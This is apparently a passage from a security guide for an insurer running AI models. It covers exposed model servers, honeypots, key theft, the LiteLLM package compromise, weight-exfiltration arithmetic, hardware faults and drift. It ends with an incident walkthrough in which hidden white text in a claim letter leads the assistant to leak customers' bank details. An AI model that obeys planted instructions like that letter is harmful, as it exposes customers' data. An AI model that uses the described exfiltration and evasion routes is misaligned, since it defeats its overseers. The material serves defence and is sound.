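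Other counts differ widely. In September 2025, Censys' *Ollama Drama* (2025) counted about 10,600 open servers, of which 1,500 answered at least one of two test questions. Cisco researchers found only 1,139 that month using Shodan, a search engine for devices on the internet. insecurestack repeated the Shodan search in April 2026 and found more than 25,000 (*EU's exposed AI infrastructure*). Shodan had become better at recognising Ollama, although insecurestack doubts that this explains the whole increase. The Shodan figures are not a reliable measure of growth, since the Censys and Shodan counts differed about ninefold in the same month.

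The security firm Cyera gives the highest estimate, about 300,000. *Ollama Bleeding Llama and Windows Auto-Update RCE* (NewMaxx, 2026) describes a flaw, disclosed by Cyera in May, that let a stranger read keys and other users' conversations from Ollama's memory with three requests. A corrected version had been available since February, so a scan should record each server's version as well as whether it is open.

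The insurer can scan all its addresses from a computer outside its network. The scan should try all 65,535 ports (numbered entrances) on each address, because Censys found over a quarter of Ollama servers on a port other than the usual one. A weekly scan has only a one-in-seven chance of finding a server that someone opens for a single day, so the insurer should also set its cloud account to send an alert whenever anyone opens a port.

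### What decoy servers record

Security researchers set up decoy servers, or honeypots, that look like real model servers but have no legitimate users. Not every visitor is an attacker. *OllamaDrama* (2026), which describes one such decoy, notes that services like Shodan and Censys contact every server they can find. The decoy also recorded clear attacks, such as requests in which attackers replaced a model's name with a file path to try to find out what files the server held.

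Large session counts can come from very few attackers. The security company GreyNoise recorded 91,403 sessions on its decoys between October 2025 and January 2026, but 80,469 (88%) came from two internet addresses in 11 days. Whoever used those addresses tried more than 73 models, usually with a harmless question such as how many states the US has. GreyNoise thinks they were looking for servers that would give them free access to paid models. It attributes another campaign in the same data to security researchers, or to people hunting for flaws to earn rewards.

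Techzine reports on an operation that found open servers, checked that they worked and sold access to them. Decoys run by Pillar Security recorded 35,000 sessions from the operation in December and January, about 972 a day.

Other attackers know AI software well. Many of their targets run LiteLLM, a gateway program that passes requests to models from different providers and holds a key for each. Wiz's *Inside 90 days of attacks on AI infrastructure* describes intruders who read LiteLLM's master key from the running program's memory because the key was not stored in a file. Others entered a mining script in the field where LiteLLM takes the command that starts a new tool. The script responded as a real tool would, so LiteLLM's connection test passed while the mining program kept running. On another decoy, an attacker hid a mining program in a folder named like the one Anthropic's Claude Code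 creates.

Wiz and GreyNoise sell defences against these attacks. Their decoys mainly attract people who scan the whole internet, so the decoys provide little evidence about attackers who choose a particular company and study its staff.

The insurer can use a decoy of its own against that kind of attacker. *InferD* (2026) provides free software for imitating a model server. If the insurer puts an imitation server inside its private network and tells nobody to use it, even a single connection is worth investigating. The main false alarms would come from the insurer's own scans, which it can recognise by their address and time. The insurer can also leave an unused decoy key in a file where a thief would look, and get an alert if anyone tries it.

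### Stolen keys and hijacked computing

A thief with one of the insurer's keys can use a paid model at the insurer's expense. Suppose the coding agents normally spend £200 a day through their key and have never spent more than £320. The insurer could set an alert at £350 a day and a hard limit at £600. The limit would cap the loss from a thief who uses the key heavily overnight at £600 a day, but a thief who spends £50 a day may never set off the alert.

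To find the quieter thief, the insurer can compare the provider's bill with its own records. If its gateway sent 40,000 requests last week and the provider billed for 43,000, and failed or repeated requests don't explain the gap, somebody else probably has the key. This works only if each service has its own key and sends every request through the gateway. The comparison also misses an intruder who sends requests through the gateway.

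Monitoring processor use can help detect attacks on the servers the insurer rents. If each claim keeps the assistant's processors busy for ten seconds, 10,000 claims a month take about 28 hours, less than 4% of the time. It would therefore be suspicious if the processors were running at 90% at three in the morning with no claims waiting. Someone mining cryptocurrency on the servers could avoid this check by running only while claims are arriving, so Wiz also recommends watching which programs start other programs. The software that serves the model rarely needs to open a command line, so an intruder may be running commands if it does.

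An attacker who uses the insurer's model is harder to detect than one who installs a cryptocurrency miner, because the server is meant to run the model. Zenity's *Proof Over Prediction* reports that attackers have used other people's open model servers to run AI agents that attack third parties. The insurer might first learn of such an attack from a victim. It would be more likely to notice first if it checked that every request to the assistant included a real claim number.

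The thieves keep changing their methods. Brandefense's *AI Gateway Exploitation* (2026) reports that by November, attackers were exploiting LiteLLM, RAGFlow and Kestra, three programs for connecting AI systems, to steal keys and install cryptocurrency miners.

### The LiteLLM package attack

In March 2026, attackers put malicious code into LiteLLM. It was a real package that many companies already used, not one whose name a coding agent had invented.

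Datadog Security Labs' *LiteLLM and Telnyx compromised on PyPI* (2026) traces the attack to March 19, when the same campaign compromised Trivy, a free tool that scans software for vulnerabilities. LiteLLM's build process ran Trivy automatically, and the tampered scanner stole the token the developers used to publish new versions on PyPI, the main public registry for Python packages.

On March 24, the attackers used that token to publish LiteLLM version 1.82.7 at 10:39 UTC and version 1.82.8 at 10:52, according to the security company Integrity360. Both contained code that stole passwords and keys. The code in the first version ran only when a program loaded LiteLLM, but installing the second version was enough to trigger it (Willison, 2026, *Malicious litellm_init.pth in litellm 1.82.8*). According to Trend Micro, the code stole cloud passwords, server login keys and secrets for Kubernetes,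 a widely used cluster scheduler, among other data. Someone with the Kubernetes secrets may be able to start jobs on many of a company's servers.

Callum McMahon, an engineer at FutureSearch, discovered the attack by accident. A plug-in in his coding tool had downloaded LiteLLM without asking, and a mistake in the malicious code made it start copies of itself until the computer ran out of memory. *LiteLLM Compromised in 46 Minutes*, from besthub.dev, puts the number of copies at about 11,000. *LiteLLM PyPI Package Hijacked* (2026) points out that without the mistake, the code would have run silently. *My minute-by-minute response to the LiteLLM malware attack* (Willison, 2026) describes how McMahon then used Claude to help confirm the theft code in an isolated copy of the package and decide what to do.

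Reports differ on the timing. besthub.dev reports that PyPI blocked the package at 11:25, while Integrity360 gives 11:48 as the time of discovery. VPNCentral's *LiteLLM PyPI breach exposed AI credentials* reports that LiteLLM's warning covers installations up to 16:00. A company deciding whether to replace its keys should use the longest window.

besthub.dev also gives a figure of 47,000 downloads. That is plausible, because a package with 95 million downloads a month, the number VPNCentral attributes to the security firm Endor Labs, would average about 100,000 in 46 minutes. Many downloads come from automatic builds, so the number of victims was probably much smaller.

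Public lists of known vulnerabilities did not help while the package was spreading. *backdoor in litellm version 1.82.7* (Schaumann, 2026) warned readers of a security mailing list the next day. The insurer's list of approved packages would have blocked both versions, because neither was on it. An alert whenever an installed package changes would catch a server that had bypassed this list. A signature might not have helped, because the attackers published from the real developers' account.

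The same rules should cover the tools that build and test the software. The attackers had changed Trivy's version labels to point to malicious code, so recording a checksum would have given protection, but recording the label "version 2" would not. A scanner doesn't need the token that publishes a finished product, so the insurer should run scanning and publishing on separate machines.

Waiting a few days before installing anything new would also have avoided this attack. But waiting also delays security fixes. Zenity saw attackers exploit a serious LiteLLM flaw within five days of its disclosure, and Wiz warns that some attackers start as soon as a fix appears in public code. The insurer could wait a week for ordinary updates and have a person check urgent security fixes the same day.

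### Theft of weights and limits on outgoing data

A large model takes time to copy over a network. If it has a trillion parameters and each takes one byte, the file is 1 terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. The time to send a file is

time = 8 × size in bytes / speed in bits per second.

At 100 megabits a second, 1 terabyte takes 80,000 seconds, or about 22 hours. If the owner limits outgoing traffic to 1 megabit a second, it takes about 93 days. The thief can shorten this by taking less:

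| What the thief takes | Size | At 100 megabits a second | At 1 megabit a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole model, at one byte per parameter | 1 terabyte | 22 hours | 93 days |
| A copy compressed to half a byte per parameter | 500 gigabytes | 11 hours | 46 days |
| A 1% part, such as a compact record of later training | 10 gigabytes | 13 minutes | 22 hours |
| The insurer's fraud model, if it is 50 megabytes | 50 megabytes | 4 seconds | 7 minutes |

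The second row is realistic. Compressing a model to half a byte (4 bits) per parameter loses some quality, but 72% of the model formats that SentinelLABS saw on open servers were 4-bit, so many people evidently find them good enough. The thief would usually have to compress the model on the owner's machines first, and a program that reads the whole weights file and writes a file half its size should set off an alert. The third row applies when the thief can legally download the original model and needs only the owner's changes to it.

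A slow connection is useful only if someone notices the theft before it ends. If the security team has an independent 5% chance of noticing each day, it has about a 5% chance of stopping a 22-hour copy, a 91% chance of stopping a 46-day copy and a 99% chance of stopping a 93-day copy. Halving the copying time from 93 to 46 days through compression therefore lowers the chance of stopping the theft only from 99% to 91%, but a thief who needs only the 1% part, which takes 22 hours to copy, will probably get away with it.

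The limit has to apply to all the servers together. If 50 servers can each send 1 megabit a second, a thief who controls them all can copy the terabyte in under two days. A busy service also can't set its limit very low. If 100,000 customers are reading answers at once and each receives 200 bytes a second, the service sends out 160 megabits a second. A thief who hid the weights in an extra 1% of traffic would need 58 days to copy them. The owner can make this kind of theft harder by letting the machines that hold the weights connect only to a separate machine that passes on text.

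An administrator stealing the file could get around the limit by sharing a copy of the server's disk with another account at the same cloud company, so that the file never crosses the limited connection, or by raising the limit. Either action should require approval from two people and trigger an alert.

These limits matter less for the insurer than for a company with a secret trillion-parameter model. Anyone can download the assistant's original model, and the fraud model is small enough for an attacker to copy out in minutes. The two models together produce perhaps 200 megabytes of text a month, so an alert at 100 megabytes a day would rarely go off by mistake, but it would miss a 50-megabyte file. The best way for the insurer to protect the fraud model is to set an alert for when any program except the serving software reads the weights, and to block data from being sent to unapproved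 addresses.

### What ordinary monitoring catches

A security team that knows nothing about AI can find open ports, mining programs, altered packages and large transfers, because these look much the same on any server. It can also catch the results of some attacks on models. Wiz saw attackers send prompts that apparently told AI agents to contact an address the attackers controlled. A connection to that address would confirm that an agent had obeyed. The team could notice and block the connection without knowing a prompt had caused it.

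It would have more trouble with activity that looks normal to anyone who doesn't know what the model is for. A stranger who asks how many states the US has does not seem to be preparing an attack, and a hijacker's requests look like any other use of the assistant. Coding agents cause the opposite problem. They open command lines all day, so an alert that works well on the claims model's server would flag them constantly. The insurer needs action checks for these agents instead.

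### The Binance theft

In October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, partly by going through an internal AI tool. Nobody has yet established how much the AI contributed to the theft. *Binance incident report* (Makhana Mornings, 2026) notes that Binance's account is preliminary and awaits independent review. The account does not show that an AI planned or carried out the theft by itself.

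*It Turns Out Binance's $6 Billion Hack Happened* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the first break-in came in June, when an engineer who wanted to install an AI coding tool clicked a malicious advertisement and downloaded a tampered copy of Homebrew, a common program for installing software. Binance noticed, replaced the computer and changed the passwords. By then the attackers had learned who else worked on the company's wallets, which hold its cryptocurrency. In September, they posed as recruiters and persuaded a second engineer to download a coding test that contained malicious code.

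*Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that on October 20, the attackers used that engineer's computer and the internal AI tool to take control of systems belonging to two wallet developers. Nine days later, they used stolen passwords to run a script against the service that approves transfers. They took 233 million units of the currency XRP within four minutes, then moved on to bitcoin and other currencies. The FBI blamed a North Korean group, but North Korea denies it.

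Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, argues that Binance's AI tool was the only new element of the hack. He said of the other steps, which included the fake recruiter and the reused passwords, "None of it required a model" (Jerusalem Post, *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*). Chowdhary (2026), in *Binance breach*, blamed ordinary laptop security a few days before Binance published its account of the AI tool. By contrast, Landymore's headline attributes the breach to employees who were writing code with AI.

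The headline overstates the role of AI coding. The tampered program could have compromised anyone installing software, and the attackers still needed a second engineer three months later. Segal's account fits the known facts better, but press reports do not explain what the AI tool did on October 20. If it could already run commands on the developers' computers, an ordinary remote-control program with the same permissions would have worked just as well. If the attackers got the model to do something it was supposed to refuse, ordinary monitoring might have recorded only an approved tool running.

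In either case, the insurer should treat its coding agents as possible routes into other systems. Each agent needs its own account, with permissions no wider than those of the person using it. The insurer should log who gave each instruction and raise an alert when an agent first reaches another employee's computer or anything connected to payments. At Binance, such an alert on October 20 would have left nine days to act.

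Segal also recommends running code from outsiders only on a disposable virtual machine, a simulated computer that the user deletes afterwards. An engineer who suspects a fake interview may keep quiet, because reporting it means admitting to looking for another job. Segal therefore advises companies to promise in advance not to punish anyone who reports one.

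## Monitoring heat, power, hardware faults and changing conditions

A model can also go wrong without an attack, because of heat, power loss, faulty hardware, dirty sensors or a change in the claims. Customers soon notice when a service stops, but wrong answers can continue unnoticed for months.

### Power and cooling

Batteries usually keep servers running when the mains supply fails, but they often don't power the cooling. Suppose ten servers that draw 10 kilowatts each stand in a sealed room with 400 cubic metres of air, which weighs about 480 kilograms. Warming that air by 1°C takes about 480 kilojoules, and the servers give off 100 kilojoules a second, so the air would warm by 12.5°C a minute. At that rate, if the room is normally at 24°C, an alarm set at 35°C would go off after 53 seconds, while an alarm for any rise of 2°C within a minute would go off after 10 seconds. A real room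 warms more slowly because the walls and equipment absorb some of the heat, but the operator still has little time.

The insurer can't read the thermometers in a rented server room, but it can usually read the temperature and speed of its processors, which slow down when they get too hot. If the assistant starts taking 15 seconds per claim instead of ten, and the processors are hotter than usual without an increase in claims, the cooling may have failed. The insurer should also have a program at another company submit a test claim every minute, because if the insurer's servers fail, any alarm running on them will fail too.

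In October 2026, a fault in an underground cable cut the main power supply to one of the three zones in Google's London region. *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026* (Haranas, 2026) reports that the failure disrupted services for about six hours and affected banks, courts and hospitals. Google partly blamed the circuit-breaker control program for not checking both the voltage and the physical position of the breakers. Low voltage alone can mean either a dead cable or an open breaker. Two of the affected services, Google Kubernetes Engine and Cloud Run, can run AI models, but Haranas does not say which AI services failed.

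Power and cooling both failed at a Dutch data centre in July, disrupting another Google zone for almost 15 hours, according to ServerNews' *Зона недоступности* (2026). outages.live's *CoreWeave* (2026) reports that liquid-cooled graphics processors in one data hall of CoreWeave, which rents out computing for AI, may have been unavailable on November 26. CoreWeave had not yet given a cause.

Physical attacks can do longer-lasting damage. In March, drone strikes on Amazon's cloud sites in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain damaged buildings and cut power, and firefighting caused water damage. Customers had to move their work to other sites. A drone also hit a Yandex site in Vladimir, according to DCD's *Third strike on Yandex data center in Russia*. Temperature and voltage sensors can't warn of a drone strike, so a company with servers near a war should keep a working copy of its service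 in another region.

DCD's *Number of data center fires and power failures has doubled since 2024* cites data from the Energy Incident Register. The number of data centres has also grown, so the risk at each site may have risen less. Hale's *The summer heat is hitting data centers hard* (2026) reports that more than half of the world's data-centre capacity is at risk from heat, drought or water shortages.

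### Flipped bits in memory

A computer stores each weight as a string of bits, each of them 0 or 1. One common 16-bit format uses one bit for the sign, five for the exponent and ten for the fraction. For most positive numbers,

value = (1 + fraction/1024) × 2^(exponent − 15).

The weight 0.5 has a fraction of 0 and an exponent of 14, which is 01110 in binary. If the first exponent bit flips, the exponent becomes 11110, or 30, and the weight becomes 32,768. If the last fraction bit flips instead, the weight becomes about 0.5005.

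In *GPUHammer*, Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) flipped single bits in five image-recognition models. Flipping the first exponent bit of one weight cut the best model's accuracy from about 80% to less than 0.1%. Flipping a bit in the fraction changed accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points. These figures come from the most damaging of 50 attempts on different weights. But with the exponent bit, it took an average of only eight attempts to destroy more than 99% of a model's accuracy.

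Error-correcting memory stores extra check bits with each small block of data. The usual kind can correct one flipped bit in a block, and can detect two flipped bits but not correct them. If three or more bits flip, it may change the wrong bit and report no uncorrectable error.

The hash that the insurer checks when it loads a model can't detect bits that flip in memory later. The insurer can calculate a checksum of the weights just after loading them and recalculate it every night. If the checksum changes, reloading the model removes the error but not the fault that caused it.

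Newer processors can have more memory errors than older ones. *Leto* (2026) cites a study in which NVIDIA's H100 had 3.2 times as many uncorrectable memory errors per processor as the older A100. The H100 also had 2.4 times as much memory, so its error rate per gigabyte was only about a third higher.

### Processors that miscalculate

Error-correcting memory does not check arithmetic. If a faulty processor multiplies 3 by 4 and gets 13, the memory will store 13 without detecting an error. Engineers call unreported errors like this silent data corruption. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026) explains that they can come from parts of the processor that have no built-in protection.

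*How Meta keeps its AI hardware reliable* (Meta, 2025) gives a rate of about one silent fault per thousand devices. At that rate, a company with eight processors has a 0.8% chance that at least one is faulty, while a company with 16,000 should expect about 16 faulty processors. Some faults appear only with certain numbers, at certain temperatures or after months of use, so a processor that passed its tests when new may fail later.

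A silent hardware fault during training can permanently damage a model's weights. *LLM-PRISM* (2026) found that the training loss, the usual measure of a model's progress, often looked normal while faults were corrupting the model. *TrainSDC* (2026) adds that the errors with the largest immediate effect are not always the most harmful, because some fade as training continues. Once a model is in use, one faulty processor can give wrong answers to everyone whose requests it handles.

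### How operators find silent faults

One way to detect hardware faults is to repeat a calculation and compare the results. During the training run described in Google's *Gemini 2.5* (2025), the system repeated any training step with suspicious measurements and compared checksums from each chip. It repeated about 0.25% of steps, and 6% of those involved real hardware errors, or about one step in 6,700 overall. The other 94% were false alarms, but checking each one required only repeating the step, not an analyst's time. The system found newly faulty chips within a few minutes. However, it would not repeat a corrupted step whose measurements looked normal.

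*Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (2026) proposes a similar check for harmful changes to the weights. When the check finds one, repeating the latest training step can largely undo the harm.

Operators can also give processors test calculations with known answers. One of Meta's tools does this during maintenance and takes 45 to 60 days to cover every machine, so a machine that develops a fault at a random time runs for about three to four weeks on average before its next test. Another tool runs very short tests alongside ordinary work and covers every machine within days.

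*Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes a related test at Meta. Engineers run the same short training job on many servers, with the same data and with settings that should produce identical results. They suspect any server whose results differ from the others. In one case, 32 neighbouring weights out of 2 trillion suddenly jumped by more than 10 million, and the engineers traced the jump to the faulty machine.

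The insurer can run 50 fixed claims through each server every hour and compare the scores with saved ones. If a fault corrupts one score in a thousand at random, a day's 1,200 test scores have a 70% chance of revealing it. But a fault that occurs only with particular numbers may never affect those 50 claims, so the insurer should also rescore a few real claims on a different server. It should allow for tiny differences between scores, because processors can round numbers differently.

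### How often hardware fails

The best public counts come from companies that train very large models. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) collects older figures from Meta and ByteDance, and Salpekar and colleagues give newer ones for a Meta job on about 32,000 processors. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) uses late-2025 data from a cluster of 504 NVIDIA B200 processors. The rates in the last column assume eight processors per server, except the rate for the newer Meta job, which Salpekar and colleagues report directly.

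| Training system | Processors | Count | Per 1,000 servers per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, Llama 3 | 16,384 | 419 interruptions in 54 days | 3.8 |
| ByteDance | 9,600 | 44,184 failures in three months | About 400 |
| B200 cluster | 504 | 17 failures in 55 days | 4.9 |
| Meta, newer job | About 32,000 | 678 interruptions | 2.3 |

ByteDance's rate is far higher, probably because it counted every failure its system detected, while Meta counted only those that interrupted training. Meta's rate fell by about 40% between the two jobs, partly because its engineers removed malfunctioning processors more aggressively.

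Memory in the graphics processors caused the most interruptions in the newer Meta job, 155. Cooling caused only two. Silent corruption and other numerical errors caused 37 (5.5%), compared with six (1.4%) that Meta attributed to silent corruption during the Llama 3 run. All 37 came from seven servers, but tracing them took several hours to several days.

Salpekar and colleagues expect a failure every 18 minutes in a training job that uses 100,000 processors. Restarting the whole job takes up to ten minutes, so Meta would spend less than half of the job's running time on useful training. The researchers raised that share to 80% by restarting only the part of the job that failed.

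### Bit flips caused by an attacker

In a Rowhammer attack, a program reads some rows of memory cells so rapidly that neighbouring rows lose charge and some of their bits flip. The attacker has to run the program on the victim's processor, which may be possible when a cloud company shares one processor among several customers.

In 2025, Lin and colleagues produced only eight bit flips, all on one of the three NVIDIA GPU models they tested. Error correction could stop that attack, but it slowed AI programs by 3% to 10%. *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) produced 72,000 to 377,000 flips per gigabyte on four workstation GPU models with error correction off. Most were single flips that error correction would have repaired, but 387 were double flips and two were triple.

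The newer attack also worked with error correction on. It crashed one processor about once an hour, and the researchers used it to take control of the whole computer. *GPUBreach* (2026) had already shown that bit flips on a graphics processor can give an attacker such control, so the harm they can do goes far beyond making a model less accurate.

The 2026 attack caused no bit flips on the tested processors with high-bandwidth memory, which most large AI servers use. A modified attack might still work on them.

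OSG (2026), a consortium that shares computing among researchers, summarises NVIDIA's updated advice. Operators should turn on error correction, restrict which parts of the main computer's memory a graphics processor can reach, and review who shares each processor. They should also monitor memory errors, memory repairs and unexpected resets. Updating the driver software is not enough. An insurer can avoid much of the risk by renting data-centre processors that no other customer uses.

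### Distinguishing a fault from an attack

Either an attack or failing hardware can cause a jump in memory errors. Graphics processors have spare rows of memory to replace faulty ones, and an attack can use them up quickly. But one processor in Lablup's cluster replaced 254 rows over 55 days, most of them within about a week, without reporting a serious error. The server then stopped recognising the processor. Lablup thinks a rapid rise like this may be a sign of failing memory.

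Lablup also examined 751 measurements taken around the time of ten hardware failures, and no single measurement stood out consistently. An operator therefore needs to combine several kinds of evidence.

| Evidence | More likely a fault | More likely an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Location | Errors stay with one processor, whatever it runs | Errors follow one user's programs to other processors |
| Timing | Errors rise with heat, load or age | Errors start and stop with a particular program |
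| Access | Only the insurer's usual software runs there | An unfamiliar program or another customer shares the processor |
| Hardware | Researchers have found no flips on this model | The model is one that researchers have attacked |

The simplest test is to move the assistant to another processor. If errors continue on the old processor but not on the new one, the old processor is probably faulty. If the assistant still produces errors on the new processor, a software bug is also possible, so the insurer should check what else was running.

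A problem that disappears after a restart is weak evidence of an attack. *Leto* reports that ByteDance fixed 22.7% of failures in 19 large training jobs by restarting on the same hardware.

Error counters have limits too. Lin and colleagues found that the count of corrected errors largely stops rising after a few thousand. A triple bit flip that the memory wrongly "corrects" does not trigger a repair, so an attacker who causes only such flips may leave little trace.

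### Worn and dirty sensors

A sensor can fail while it continues to send believable readings. Suppose the insurer's post room scans paper letters for the assistant, and a speck of dirt on the scanner leaves a thin vertical line down every page. If the line falls between the "£" and the "4" in "£450", the assistant may read "£1450". That is still below £5,000, so the service could pay it automatically.

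Staff can scan a printed test page each morning and have a program compare the result with the original. During the day, the program can look for a dark line in the same place on many different letters. Ordinary letters rarely share such a line, but printed forms do, so the program should ignore known forms.

Wear is harder to notice because it happens slowly. If the scanner's lamp loses 0.5% of its brightness each week, a program that compares each week with the last will never raise an alarm, but after a year the lamp will have lost 23%. The program should compare the brightness with a measurement from when the scanner was new.

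The thermometers that protect servers need checking as well. Real temperatures vary slightly, so a reading that stays exactly the same for hours probably comes from a broken thermometer. When two thermometers disagree, an operator can't tell which is wrong, but a third may show which. But three thermometers of the same age and make may wear in the same way and all give the same wrong temperature.

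### Changes in the claims

Input drift is a change in the data a model receives. A common measure is the population stability index (PSI), which compares the old and new shares of each category:

PSI = sum of (new share − old share) × ln(new share / old share),

where ln is the natural logarithm. Suppose the insurer compares this month's claims with those it used to validate the fraud model.

| Type of claim | Old share | New share | Contribution to PSI |
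|---|---|---|---|
| Motor accident | 50% | 40% | −0.10 × ln(0.8) = 0.022 |
| Water damage | 30% | 30% | 0 |
| Storm damage | 20% | 30% | 0.10 × ln(1.5) = 0.041 |

The total is about 0.06. Analysts customarily treat a PSI below 0.1 as a small change, and one above 0.25 as a large one.

These limits ignore the number of claims. If nothing has really changed, chance alone produces an average PSI of about

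(number of categories − 1) / number of new claims,

provided that the old shares come from a much larger sample. With 20 categories and 100 claims, that is 0.19, so the insurer would get frequent false alarms. With three categories and 10,000 claims, it is only 0.0002. The insurer's 0.06 is therefore almost certainly a real change, even though it is below the customary limit.

The PSI is good at detecting sudden errors, such as the earlier change from pounds to pence. Suppose 50% of claims are normally under £500, 30% are between £500 and £5,000, and 20% are above £5,000. If the error changes those shares to 1%, 4% and 95%, the PSI is 3.6.

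Input drift does no harm if the model is equally accurate on every type of claim. Suppose instead that the fraud model wrongly flags 4% of honest motor and water claims and 9% of honest storm claims. The change in claim shares then raises its overall false alarm rate from 5% to 5.5%, or about 49 more false alarms a month. The insurer may decide to accept them, but it should check the error rate for storm claims before it retrains the model.

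### Lower accuracy without a change in the claims

A model can also lose accuracy when its inputs look the same but the correct answers change. For example, new owners might take over an honest garage and start billing for repairs they never do. Their claims could look just like the garage's earlier, honest ones.

Changes in fraud can also be too small to affect the PSI much. Suppose half of all claims come from garages on the insurer's approved list, but none of the 200 monthly frauds do. If all the fraudsters switch to approved garages, their share of claims rises from 50% to 52%, and the PSI is only 0.0016. Yet the model may now treat these frauds like honest claims and miss 190 of them instead of 30.

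The number of flagged claims would give an earlier sign, because it would fall from about 660 to 500. But it could fall just as much if fraud became less common. The insurer can tell which has happened from the 300 random unflagged files that investigators open each month. If the model were missing more fraud, they would find about six frauds in those files instead of the usual one.

A smaller loss of accuracy takes longer to confirm. If the number of missed frauds rose from 30 to 90 a month, investigators would find about three in the 300 files. They would also find at least three in about 7% of normal months, so one such month is weak evidence of a decline. Over six months, they would find about 17 instead of six, which would be unlikely to happen by chance.

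## Responding to alerts and testing again

Suppose the insurer's developers gave the assistant a new tool three weeks ago for checking whether a policy was in force on the date of a loss. The tool could also return customers' bank details, and nobody asked the validator to test the change. At 2:10 on a Saturday morning, an action check raises an alert because the assistant, while reading a letter about a burst pipe, requested the bank details on a different customer's claim from the tool.

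### Confirm the alert

The analyst on duty opens the log and compares the visible letter with the text the assistant received. The letter contains a line of white type with an instruction to look up other claims and write their bank details in the "cause of loss" field, which customers can see on their claim page. The tool's own log shows that it returned the details. By 2:50 the analyst has confirmed an attack and a leak of personal data.

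The analyst then rates how serious the incident is. *When the Playbook Breaks* (Meghnagi, Ciccarelli and colleagues, 2026) recommends considering what the model could have reached as well as what it did. It cites a method from OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes security guidance, which scores five kinds of impact from 1 to 4 and uses the highest score. If this incident scores 4 for confidentiality and 1, 1, 2 and 2 for the rest, its rating is 4. An average would give 2, which might delay the response.

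### Save the evidence and stop the harm

The Coalition for Secure AI's *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025) recommends making forensic copies before containing an incident. That is good advice when containment would destroy evidence, for example by wiping an assistant's memory of past conversations. But removing the assistant's access to a tool destroys no evidence, and waiting could expose more customers. The analyst should therefore remove that access first, hide the affected claim pages, and then copy the letter, the assistant's instructions and settings, its raw outputs and the logs of every system it contacted.

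Meghnagi and colleagues advise preparing several levels of containment for each AI system, so that staff can disconnect one tool within minutes without shutting down the whole service. If the analyst isn't sure that removing the tool is enough, the next level is to send every letter to a handler. At 10,000 claims a month and three minutes a letter, that takes about 17 hours of work a day. Closing the service would be safest but would also stop payments to honest customers.

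### Find the cause and the reach

Engineers can often reproduce an ordinary software fault by sending the same input again, but an AI model may not repeat its mistake, as Microsoft notes. If the hostile letter works in one run out of ten on average, there is a 35% chance that it will fail in all of ten attempts. The investigators therefore reconstruct the attack from the logs, and run the letter on an isolated copy of the system only to estimate how often it works.

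People investigating an alert may want a language model's help analysing hostile text, but a commercial model's safeguards can make it refuse. Meghnagi and colleagues suggest having an alternative ready, such as an open-weight model in an isolated environment. That model should have no access to tools, in case the text manipulates it too.

The insurer searches the logs and finds the same hidden text in six letters. The assistant followed the text in two of them, and the tool returned the bank details of 31 customers. The tool could have returned the details of all 200,000 customers, so without its log the insurer might have had to warn all of them. The Cyber Security Centre for the Isle of Man warns that without logs of prompts, tool calls and retrieved sources, it can be hard to prove what data an attacker reached.

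The attack depended on the model following the instructions in the letter and on two ordinary software faults. The tool returned data the assistant didn't need, and the "cause of loss" field accepted any text. The developers should fix those faults first. If the tool can't return bank details, the attack fails even when the assistant follows the letter.

Rewording the assistant's instructions is a weaker fix because its effect is hard to check. By the validator's formula for zero failures, the failure rate could still be almost 10% after 30 runs without a failure.

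### Restore the service

Before the insurer restores the assistant's tool, someone other than the developers should test the assistant with the six letters and many variations on them. The assessor should also repeat the assistant's ordinary tests, since a fix can change seemingly unrelated behaviour. For example, a new instruction to ignore commands in letters might make the assistant ignore an honest customer's correction to an earlier letter. The insurer can then restore the tool for one letter in ten, with a handler checking each result, before restoring it for all letters.

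Restoring an older version is a common emergency fix for software, but restoring an older model also brings back its weaknesses. If the insurer replaced the assistant's previous model in August because it followed hidden instructions more often than the new one, restoring it might make the next attack easier. The inventory of approved models should therefore record why the insurer retired each version, and the insurer should run the current attack tests on an old version before restoring it.

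Poisoned training data is harder to undo. If a fraud ring had taught the fraud model to trust one repair shop, deleting the ring's claims from the training data would not change the model's weights. The insurer would have to retrain the model without those claims, or return to a version trained before the ring filed its first claim, and validate the result. Meanwhile, investigators could review every claim that mentions the shop. The Coalition for Secure AI also recommends tracking which user inputs enter later training data, so the insurer should keep the six hostile letters out of any future training set.

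### What to test again

The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026) call for an independent assessment at least once a year, and again after significant changes such as a new model or a security incident. A yearly assessment may catch changes that nobody noticed, but it would have come far too late for the assistant's new tool. The amount of retesting should depend on what the event could have affected.

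| Event | Test again | Usually no need to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| A supplier changes a hosted model without notice | Every job that uses the model, on fixed tasks with known answers | Tests of code the old version wrote, since that code has not changed |
| A model gets a new tool or permission | Everything the tool can reach, using hostile inputs, and the model's normal job | Tests of other models that can't use the tool |
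| Drift passes a set limit | Error rates on the kinds of claim that changed, or a full validation if the insurer retrains the model | Tests on kinds of claim that have not changed, unless the insurer retrains |
| A confirmed attack | The route it used, variations on it, and other systems with the same weakness, then all the standard tests after the fix | Tests of systems that share no code, data or tools with the one attacked |
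| A new class of vulnerability | A search of all code, model files and logs for the flaw, then attacks on the parts that have it | Attacks on parts where the search rules the flaw out |

The insurer's own assistant can't change unnoticed, because the loading program checks its hash. But a supplier could change the hosted model that reviews the insurer's code. To detect this, the insurer can test the reviewer every week on the same 100 planted flaws. Suppose it usually catches 90 but this week catches 80, missing 13 it used to catch and catching three it used to miss. Chance would produce such a lopsided change only about 2% of the time. The insurer should then ask the supplier what changed, and have another reviewer check the important code changes accepted since the last good result.

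### Who has to be told, and when

Several reporting deadlines are shorter than a typical investigation. The table gives the main ones.

| Rule | Who reports | Deadline | When it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU and UK data protection law (GDPR) | Organisations responsible for personal data, unless a breach is unlikely to put people at risk | 72 hours after becoming aware of the breach | Since 2018 |
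| EU Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) | Financial firms, including most insurers | First notice within 4 hours of classifying an incident as major, and within 24 hours of becoming aware of it | Since January 2025 |
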